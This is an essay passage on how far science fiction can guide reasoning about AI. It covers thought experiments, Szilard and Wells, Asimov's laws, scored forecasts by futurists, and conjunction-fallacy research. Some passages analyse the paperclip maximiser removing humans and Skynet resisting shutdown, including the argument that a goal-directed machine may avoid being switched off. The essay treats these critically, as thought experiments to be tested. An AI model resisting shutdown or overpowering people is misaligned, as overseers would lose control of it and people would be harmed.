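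The possibilities people consider also depend on which authors they read. In Henry Farrell's *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026), he and Dan Wang argue that Silicon Valley likes to present its ambitions in terms of 1950s science fiction about humanity spreading through the stars. They think the future looks more like Dick's novels of the 1960s, which are full of deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious. An engineer who has read only Asimov will consider different possibilities from one who has read only Dick, and both will miss some.

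### Are thought experiments arguments in disguise?

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about thought experiments, since it isn't obvious how anyone can learn about the world by imagining things. The usual test case is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle's followers held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On their view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, and Galileo concluded that, air resistance aside, all bodies fall at the same speed.

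The philosopher John Norton thinks Galileo's thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. The stones and the string make it easier to follow, but one could write down the premises and reach the same conclusion without them. Writing down the premises reveals a hidden one, that the speed of a fall depends only on weight. If speed also depended on what a body was made of, the argument would not show that a lead ball and a wooden one fall together.

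James Robert Brown disagrees. He accepts that many thought experiments work through argument, but says a few let us perceive a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye, much as some philosophers think we perceive mathematical truths. In his view, a reader of Galileo's thought experiment sees that all bodies must fall at the same rate. The *Introduction* (2018) to a collection of papers on thought experiments says Brown has defended this theory since 1986, and that other philosophers have called it "absurd" and "funny".

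Catherine Elgin compares thought experiments to samples. A paint card shows a buyer a colour by being that colour, and its size and shape don't matter. She argues that a thought experiment or a novel can similarly display a feature that also occurs in the real world but is hard to notice there among everything else. She thinks this can improve our understanding even when the story is false and contains no argument.

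On Norton's view, a reader who learns something about AI from a novel should be able to write it down as premises and a conclusion, without the characters. Others can then dispute the premises. If nothing remains after the characters are removed, the novel contained no argument about AI, however moving it was.

Brown's view would give fiction a larger role if a novel could reveal a law about how machines must behave. But an AI system's behaviour depends on how people built and trained it, so there may be no such law to perceive. Even if there is one, a reader would need to tell a real perception of it from a mistaken one. In *Eureka Heuristic*, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) report experiments in which a sudden feeling of insight predicted correct solutions to problems. They also warn of an "insight fallacy", the mistake of concluding that an idea must be true because it came with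 that feeling. Psychologists can check the answers to their problems, but someone who finishes a novel feeling that they finally understand AI has nothing to check the feeling against. One commenter on Dai's post had felt this way about George Orwell's *1984*, and later decided that it had made him too paranoid.

Elgin's view suits novels best, since it explains why a scene can be instructive even if the reader can't extract an argument from it. Heinlein's computer Mike, who seems to favour the judge he wants to please, may help a reader to notice the same tendency in a chatbot. But a scene, like any sample, is useful only to someone who knows which of its features to look at and knows that it matches the real thing. Nobody has checked novelists' machines against real ones in the way a paint company checks its colour cards against its paint.

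Rachel Cooper describes a thought experiment as a "what if" question that people answer by adjusting their picture of the world. If they can make all the necessary changes and the picture is still consistent, they may conclude that the imagined case is possible. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, it is impossible. An author of hard science fiction does something like this over the length of a novel. But novelists can skip steps, and a plot can seem consistent only because the author left something unexplained, such as how a machine gets its power. Even a fully consistent plot would show only that its events are possible, not that they will happen.

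### Novels as long thought experiments

Some philosophers count novels and films as thought experiments. Stuart, Fehige and Brown list works that could qualify, including *Animal Farm*, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, *The Matrix*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a Jackson Pollock painting. Noël Carroll, whom they cite, used the comparison to defend literature against critics who said that novels can't teach us anything because they contain neither evidence nor arguments. Carroll replied that philosophers learn from invented cases all the time, and that it would be unfair to allow this in a philosophy journal and forbid it in a novel.

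David Egan replied in a 2016 article that we treat thought experiments and fiction differently. Philosophers use a thought experiment to argue for something and reject it if it leads to the wrong conclusion, but nobody rejects *Hamlet* on those grounds. Egan accepts that a reader can build a thought experiment from a situation in a novel, but the reader then has to supply the argument.

Egan's position fits the AI examples better. *The Matrix* is useful to a philosopher asking how anyone knows they aren't living in a simulation, and that question doesn't depend on whether machines would want to keep people in capsules. A viewer who took from the film a belief about how machines behave would be accepting something its makers never argued for.

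*Learning from counterfactuals* suggests that people can also learn from fiction how they themselves react. Someone who is horrified by an invented future still finds out something about what they value. A commenter warned that these reactions can mislead. An author might wrongly believe that some policy would make everyone happy, and write a moving novel in which it does. Readers who enjoy the ending may come to favour the policy, when all they have learned is that they like people to be happy.

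### What Leo Szilard took from H. G. Wells

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) is the usual example of a story that influenced science. In the novel, scientists learn to release atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in the 1950s. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932 and later worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release that energy. This sequence of events does not by itself show that he got the idea from Wells.

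Szilard's own account is different. He remembered that the book had impressed him greatly, but he took it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* likewise says that he did not count the novel as part of his inspiration. He traced his interest to a conversation with Otto Mandl, who thought humanity could avoid wars by devoting itself to leaving the Earth. Szilard replied that leaving would take atomic energy.

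In the autumn of 1933, Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". While crossing a London street, it occurred to Szilard that an element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each of those could split another atom, so the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Wells had not described a chain reaction like this. His fictional bombs use a made-up element and keep exploding for weeks.

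The idea was still a hypothesis, because Szilard didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, but only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He later tested indium, which didn't work either, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that "all the things which H. G. Wells had predicted appeared suddenly real". He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the possibility independently, detected them too, and a French team published the same discovery that month.

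Szilard took from Wells a sense of what would follow if the physics worked. When he applied for the patent in 1934, he assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret, explaining that he understood the danger because he had read Wells. In 1939 he wanted physicists to stop publishing their results on neutrons. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and put it at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

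The novel therefore seems to have affected Szilard's caution more than his physics. The evidence is only his own recollection from decades later, and in one version he misdated the novel by twenty years. Rabi also saw the danger, and he didn't need the novel to see it. Wells's premise itself drew on the work of scientists. He followed Rutherford, William Ramsay and Frederick Soddy, all of whom the novel mentions, and added a war to the idea that Szilard later read.

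### Asimov's robots and their rules

Yudkowsky was tired of hearing comparisons to Isaac Asimov's robots, among others. Asimov stated his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction; it must obey orders unless this would break the First Law; and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the first two. Most of the plots are about the laws going wrong, so it is odd that people sometimes cite them as a proposal for making AI safe.

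In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium they need to survive. They give the order casually, so his drive to obey it is weak. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers strengthened his drive to protect himself. There is danger near the selenium pool, so he approaches until the two drives balance, then circles the pool at that distance. One of the men finally walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law compels Speedy to rescue him.

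Norton's method works well here. Let *O* be the strength of the order and *D*(*r*) the strength of Speedy's self-protection at distance *r* from the pool, which grows as he gets closer. He stops where

*D*(*r*) = *O*

The plot of Asimov's "Runaround" depends on an easily missed assumption that the laws of robotics act as forces of varying strength. If the order always took priority over self-protection, as the wording of the laws implies, the robot Speedy would walk to the pool and collect the selenium instead of getting stuck. Engineers could take from this the hypothesis that a system which weighs several goals against each other may settle into behaviour that achieves none of them. They would have to examine a real system to find out whether it weighs its goals this way.

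Other stories are about what the laws mean. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear and causes much more pain later. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a company removes the part of the First Law about inaction from some of its robots, because robots with the full law keep pulling workers away from harmless doses of radiation. An angry worker tells one of the modified robots to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it.

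Asimov's stories illustrate well how hard it is to write down what people want. But he chose failures that made good plots, so we can't use his stories to judge how often rules fail or whether anyone would notice in time. They also don't describe how engineers make AI systems now. Modern systems learn their behaviour from huge amounts of data and from feedback. Even if their makers give them written principles, nobody can install a law in them as firmly as Asimov's robot makers did. Evidence on whether these systems follow their instructions has to come from tests.

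### Paperclips and the Terminator

The commenter who wanted serious analysis instead of storytelling illustrated the difference with *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser. The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003, is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is intelligent enough to turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. It closely resembles his machine that turns the solar system into a calculator.

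Nobody is meant to think that a stationery company will destroy the world. Bostrom built the case to isolate the assumption that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that people find worthless. Suppose the machine always takes the action *a* with the highest expected number of paperclips:

choose *a* to maximise E(paperclips | *a*)

This formula does not include human beings, so the machine gives no weight to their survival unless it affects the number of paperclips. People's bodies, farms and cities are made of atoms the machine could use, and people might try to switch it off. If it is powerful enough, it will therefore remove people, without hatred or desire for revenge.

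The argument would be the same with postage stamps instead of paperclips, as Norton would expect of a good thought experiment. It refutes the claim that a machine must be malicious to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. To show that, one would need to know whether training produces systems that pursue a single fixed goal so relentlessly, which some critics doubt, and whether such a system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom assumed both to see what would follow.

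In the *Terminator* films, a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war. It later sends robots back in time to kill the leader of the human resistance or his mother. Most of this can't be turned into an argument about AI, because the time travel and the chases are there to make the films exciting. A commenter on Dai's post said that the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot in the second film, had first given him the idea of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently. He admitted that an efficient T-1000 would have ended the film by killing its target as soon as it had a clear view.

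In Terminator 2, Skynet resists when its operators try to shut it down, and the scene contains a useful idea. A machine usually can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a machine with almost any goal might have a reason to avoid shutdown. This reasoning doesn't require Skynet to be self-aware or afraid, and it applies equally to the paperclip maximiser. A viewer could have worked this out from the film in 1991, but only by ignoring Skynet's self-awareness, which the film presents as the cause of the trouble. Researchers can test the idea by placing a real AI system in a situation where shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task and observing what it does.

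## How often have science fiction writers been right?

If science fiction writers usually predicted technology correctly, researchers would have good reason to test ideas from novels before most other people's ideas. Admirers often argue that these writers are good at prediction by listing their successes. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits Arthur C. Clarke with predicting the iPad, Isaac Asimov with online education and Douglas Adams with ebooks, and concludes that such authors have a "formidable track record". It also counts Ray Bradbury's prediction that we would reach Mars as a success, although only robots have landed there so far.

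A list like this leaves out the misses. To find out how often writers are right, someone has to collect all of an author's predictions and score each one.

### What Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted outside their fiction

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reported on an attempt to do this. Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, which he took from the economist Tyler Cowen, was that we should first check how well past thinkers predicted the future, without picking the ones who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose names he found by looking up a phrase he vaguely remembered, "the Big Three of science fiction". All three were famous for entertaining stories, so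 he thought their nonfiction would show what to expect from thoughtful people who weren't specialists in forecasting.

He asked Arb Research, a research group, to do the scoring, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, published the results. Arb scored no fiction at all. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand. Contractors helped to mark each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

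1. people generally knew it already
2. experts agreed on it
3. it was speculative but followed a trend
4. it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
5. it was prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, and Karnofsky then counted only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. Both the table and his percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

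| Author | All predictions right | About technology itself | About its effects on the economy or culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov and Clarke got a little under half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about a third (closer to 35% in Karnofsky's own summary). All three predicted technology's capabilities better than its effects on the economy or culture. Their work is therefore probably least reliable as a guide to how AI will affect jobs and politics.

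In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected people to read documents and book passages on their phone screens, which Karnofsky thinks would have been an impressive prediction even in 2004. But Asimov was wrong that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground, and that there would be a World's Fair in 2014, where visitors would watch life-size ballets performed inside a revolving transparent cube.

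Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. He had written in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Many of his correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting, and Karnofsky found these less impressive than Asimov's.

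Heinlein got some credit for saying that time travel would not happen. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was certain to be right.

Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. Leech was slightly less positive, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A Scientific American review of Asimov's predictions noted that he missed the internet, and that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. AI has recently been an exception, advancing faster than most forecasters expected.

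### Disputes over the marks

Vague predictions are hard to mark. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite eight years later. Arb still marked him wrong, because in context he was writing about ordinary people retiring to the Moon. He also predicted that a giant radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this right because planes have autopilots, then changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected that Heinlein clearly meant central control from the ground. The reader would have called it a complete miss. Arb offered $5 for each mark a critic persuaded it to change, which is a sensible way to find errors but can't settle what an author meant.

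In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer checked some of the marks with a language model. He gave OpenAI's o1 an article by Asimov in the *Toronto Star* and asked it to find and mark the predictions. Arb had found 14 and the model found 15. Ten of Arb's predictions matched ones on the model's list, and the model gave seven of them the same mark as Arb. Where the marks differed, the model's were generally lower. Ten predictions from one article are a small sample, but if this level of agreement is typical, using a different marker could change about three marks in ten.

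### A much harsher review

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestseller *Megatrends*, predicted, for example, a society oriented towards the future, which almost any outcome would satisfy. Of those with enough clear predictions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

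Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu checked the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support this figure, and found that 4 of the 59 he could judge were right. Those four tended to be dull, such as the prediction that no huge economic collapse would stop growth. The bold ones mostly failed because Kurzweil assumed that growth would keep accelerating in nearly every field. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year per year. In the United States, it was rising by about 0.2 years per year at the time.

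Dixon's errors are different, and may be more useful to people who think about AI. He could get a trend roughly right and still misjudge its consequence. In 1998 he correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, and inferred that households would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't put the two predictions together and see that people with mobiles would hardly need more lines at home.

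According to Luu, futurists keep their reputations by making vague predictions and claiming credit when anything similar happens, and by making many predictions but mentioning only the successes. A person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to list on a website.

The futurists Luu graded were not science fiction writers. One of them, Kaku, explicitly set himself apart from science fiction writers in *Visions* (1997), contrasting the consensus of working scientists with popular predictions by those writers and other "consumers of technology". Luu's 3% accuracy rate for Kaku is far below the rate Arb found for the science fiction writers, although Luu and Arb used different standards.

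### Why the two reviews disagree

Part of the difference comes from whom the reviewers chose. Karnofsky and Luu both tried to avoid picking people who had turned out to be right. But people become well-known futurists by making exciting claims, which may favor those who make wild claims. Karnofsky's method may have unintentionally selected for accuracy. Asimov wrote a huge amount about science and often spoke in public about the future, so he was not a casual guesser. Readers may also have stopped reading novelists whose futures soon looked ridiculous, in which case only the better predictors could become the Big Three.

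Luu also marked more strictly. He objected that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which he regards as misses. Counting every prediction in Arb's ambiguous category as wrong lowers Asimov's share of correct predictions from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu would leave out the truly ambiguous ones, but he would also reject some that Arb marked right. One was a series of questions about whether computers might make professional sport too predictable, which asserts nothing. Another said that society "may well" use computers to foster creativity, which can't turn out false. Others said only that an existing trend would continue. Even after allowing for the near misses, Luu accepts that the three writers did significantly better than his futurists.

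Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to judge the same evidence. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong had rated 105 of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that predictions rated false or weakly false outnumbered those rated true or weakly true by almost three to one, but still called Kurzweil's overall record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". He also pointed out that Karnofsky's percentages came from adding up all the votes. Because volunteers could skip predictions, these totals don't show what share of the predictions were right. Luu is correct about the arithmetic. Whether Kurzweil deserves any credit for a record with few true predictions but many "weakly true" ones depends on what the predictions are used for.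 A prediction that comes true ten years late may satisfy someone looking for ideas, but not someone planning a factory, who needs the date.

A more serious problem is that neither reviewer can say what a good score would be. Suppose someone makes 20 independent predictions and gets 10 right. If a sensible person of the time would have given each prediction a 50% chance, 10 is the score we would expect from someone with no special insight. If that person would have given each a 10% chance, someone with no special insight would do this well only about 7 times in a million.

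Published hit rates vary widely for this reason. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against people with unrealistic opinions. Experts judged that about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* were accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for 81 statements. It also cites an earlier study in which accuracy ranged from 0.80 for computers and communications to below 0.50 for some other technologies. These numbers don't show that military forecasters are better than Asimov, since nobody knows whether their questions were as hard as his.

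Arb tried to deal with this by rating difficulty, but people in 2022 had to guess what had seemed obvious in 1964. Scoring what sceptics of the time said about the same technologies would help. *Futurism's Track Record* offers an impression based on many old predictions and histories, though not a systematic survey. In this account, educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists judge this far better, but they often expect things too soon and are bad at guessing which inventions will sell or how society will change. AI is one of its examples, since in 1955 very few intellectuals apart from Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good thought that machines with general intelligence were feasible.

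If this impression is right, a futurist who gets only half of their predictions right may still be a better guide to what is possible than the educated people who dismiss those predictions. Karnofsky goes further and argues that we should take seriously the idea that AI will transform this century, even if we can't tell whether forecasts about AI are as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, so the argument depends on a fair chance that the forecasts are more like Asimov's.

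Karnofsky also expects AI forecasters to do better than novelists guessing casually, because the forecasters survey experts, spend thousands of hours weighing arguments and train themselves to state probabilities. Luu replies that probabilities don't help if the understanding behind them is poor. He cites a model Karnofsky relied on, which estimates the chance of transformative AI by 2100. The estimate was 34% if computing stopped getting cheaper and 88% if it became free and unlimited. Someone without deep expertise in computer hardware had guessed how much cheaper it would get. Luu's objection applies to that model, but it doesn't rule out that more careful forecasters do better than casual ones.

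### What the better predictors had in common

Since everyone on his original list did badly, Luu added a few people he remembered as having been right. He admits that this brings back the selection problem he and Karnofsky had tried to avoid. One of the people he added was the programmer Steve Yegge, who published nine predictions about computing in 2004 and got about half right. Luu doubts that this was luck, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. Luu also added the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, whose memos became public in a court case. In the memos, they predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and would matter more than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it.

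These people knew their subject in detail. Kurzweil, by contrast, extrapolated curves for computer performance when undergraduates in the field were already learning why those curves would soon bend. Luu says that some of Microsoft's memos seemed eerily prescient to him until he joined Google in 2013 and found that many trends invisible to outsiders were fairly obvious from the inside.

The better predictors also studied their own mistakes. Yegge thought that readers discussing Luu's review of his predictions had marked him too generously. Microsoft's executives wrote about why their products had failed. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

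Luu's findings largely agree with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which Luu avoided reading about until he had nearly finished his own. Tetlock studied a different group, who answered narrow questions mostly outside their own fields and did well by digging into the details. But knowledge doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, whose information was as good as his colleagues' had been a decade earlier, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market.

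This suggests that fiction by people who know the technology well deserves more attention, but the evidence is indirect because neither review looked at novels.

### How well stories matched the AI that engineers built

Novels are harder to score for accuracy than essays, because their authors don't claim that the events will happen. The paper on military forecasts includes a work of fiction among its sources, but cautions against judging such a work by its accuracy, however prescient it is. In November 2026, Yu instead listed the main features of how AI actually developed and scored famous stories on how closely they matched.

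The features fall into three groups. "Creation" covers how people build the AI, including whether it learns from large amounts of data and from human feedback. "Capabilities" covers what it can do, including whether its abilities are uneven and whether it makes discoveries. "Deployment" covers how people use it and who makes money from it. The total, out of 100, measures resemblance, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that 65% of an author's predictions came true.

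| Story | Creation (of 10) | Capabilities (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 61 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 60 |

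Chiang's novella ranks first mainly because of its deployment score, 8.5 out of 10. In the story, the company Blue Gamma sells digital companions, which their trainers teach, reward and correct over several years. The company then collapses, the companions' virtual world becomes outdated, and the trainers have to find money to move them to a new one. Yu thinks these problems feel more like the software business than science fiction. The technical match is weaker, since Chiang's companions grow up slowly, like children, while real companies train a single large language model on a huge amount of text.

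Liu's story is about an AI that learns from human writing and produces a book of provocative arguments, which a researcher at first takes credit for. The story appeared three years after Google engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so Liu could watch the technology developing and had to imagine less of it than the four earlier writers in the table.

Heinlein's computer Mike gets full marks for human feedback, because he learns humour from jokes that Mannie and Wyoh have graded. He is also the best match of the five for capabilities. He can handle lunar engineering and help to run a revolution, but he can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny, and real AI systems have similarly uneven abilities. However, Mike wakes up when his components outnumber the neurons in a human brain, which is not how anyone built modern AI.

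Heinlein had the worst record of the Big Three in nonfiction, yet this novel ranks fourth. The two results don't conflict, because a writer who forecasts poorly can still invent a scene that later resembles something real. Yu picked one of Heinlein's many books and credited it for a scene that Heinlein never offered as a forecast.

The five highest-ranked stories would have prepared a reader better for the business of AI companions than for the events of 2026. All five score zero for research discovery, although AI systems now prove new theorems and speed up AI research. None scores more than 2 out of 5 for scaling, the way AI systems gain abilities as companies train larger ones on more data. Yu found no story from before 2017 that showed the quick progress from chatbots to mathematical discovery, and none that clearly described the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh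 how different parts of a text relate to one another.

The ranking is one person's judgement. Yu chose which features to score after seeing how AI had turned out, and someone who made a similar list in ten years might choose others. The order also depends on how much each group of features counts. Yu's totals fit a weighting of about 40% for creation, 35% for capabilities and 25% for deployment. If the groups counted equally, *Avogadro Corp*, a novel about an email program that starts to protect its own future, would move from fifth to second among these five, so the differences between second and fifth place are too small to mean much.

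### Why we remember the hits

Yu looked at famous stories, and a story may be famous partly because it seems to have come true. In a discussion of *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader complained that futurists had completely failed to predict home computers and the web. Another pointed to Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which has networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third replied that pulp science fiction was so plentiful and varied that one could find a plausible match for almost any invention.

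The third reader's point is easy to work out. Suppose magazines published 5,000 stories about future machines, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resembling a particular invention by luck. The probability of at least one match is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so someone would almost certainly be able to produce a "prophetic" story even if no writer had any foresight at all. These numbers are invented, and Leinster may well have thought harder about computers than his rivals did. But the match alone can't show that he did. We would need to know how many other stories about computers he and his contemporaries wrote, and what those got wrong.

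People also choose hits within a single novel. Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in about 2025, and Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) praises it for correctly predicting widespread wireless broadband and very small payments of the kind Uber uses. Publishers Weekly's review at the time, *Rainbows End*, describes a world in which people use high-tech contact lenses to work with computers in their clothes, and medicine has restored the mind of a poet with Alzheimer's disease. Readers in 2006 would have seen the lenses as the novel's main prediction about computing, but most people in 2026 still use a phone instead.

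The computer scientist John Regehr noticed a similar miss in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, whose characters connect their brains directly to a computer network but still use pay phones and have no mobiles. According to the Big Issue, Asimov told how his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

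Writers can also get too little credit because people forget how strange their correct predictions once seemed. Leech observes that ideas often go from ludicrous to ordinary without anyone noticing the change. Asimov predicted that people would read documents on a phone. Now that this is common, readers may skip over that prediction and laugh at the one about hovering cars.

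## What does a vivid story do to a reader's judgement?

Yudkowsky had only anecdotes to show that films distort how people reason about AI. Psychologists have run experiments on parts of the problem since the 1970s, though mostly about elections, sport and crime. They have found fairly consistently that people think an event is more likely just after imagining it, or after reading a plausible account of how it could happen. How much this should worry readers of novels or scenarios about AI depends on what causes the effect and how easily people can correct it.

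### How a plausible cause raises an estimate

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students at a Canadian university to estimate the chances of several events in the following year. Half of the students were asked about a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned, and their average estimate was 3.1%. But any such Californian flood is also a North American flood, so by the conjunction rule the more detailed scenario can't be more probable.

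Professional forecasters made the same error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations at 0.47%. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a forecast of a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the estimated chance less, from 0.22% to 0.36%.

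Each forecaster in these experiments saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't thought of. If so, the longer description did what Wei Dai says a novel can do, and the mistake was the others' low estimate.

This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it doesn't explain all the results, because many people make the error even when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. For another group, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and only 29% made the error. Both versions had the same amount of detail, but only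 Mr F.'s own age helps to explain his heart attack.

Motives have a similar effect. Another group of students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. Of these students, 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he was a drug addict". Among students whose version added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked the killing higher. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises an estimate most reliably if it is reasonable, fairly likely by itself and not the first thing a reader would think of. Novelists are good at inventing such motives. An engineer who lets an AI escape because she was bribed may therefore seem more believable than one who simply lets it escape.

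Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the wrong probability. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and would lead to a diplomatic break 30% of the time. Then

P(invasion and break) = 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3%. But a reader who has just pictured Russian tanks in Warsaw finds it natural to ask how the Americans would respond, which is the question with the 30% answer. The reader may know that the invasion is itself unlikely and lower the estimate, but not by enough. A story makes this mistake easy, because by the middle of it the reader has accepted everything in the first half.

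The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear if the questions are about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's general approach but much less so to his attempt to discredit the original findings. Asking about frequencies doesn't always prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of 147 students still gave a higher percentage for the second group, which is part of the first. It is also harder to think in frequencies about the future of AI than about men in a survey, because there will be only one future.

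People sometimes recognise the error when it is explained to them. In another problem, people could bet on one of several sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. In one version, 63% preferred a sequence of six rolls to the same sequence without its last roll, although the shorter one must come up whenever the longer one does. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students arguments for the shorter and the longer sequence in a similar pair, 76% recognised which argument was correct. The same kind of argument was much less effective for a question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. When she is described only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone gets this right. People seem to find the logic harder to apply to a character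 than to a die, so they may also find it hard to apply when reasoning from novels.

Tversky and Kahneman thought planners could still use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on an estimate. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because a scenario favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps. A careful plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely, and no single story conveys their combined probability. A scenario in which an AI project succeeds step by step may therefore make success seem more probable than failure, even if the two are equally likely.

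### Imagining an event and then expecting it

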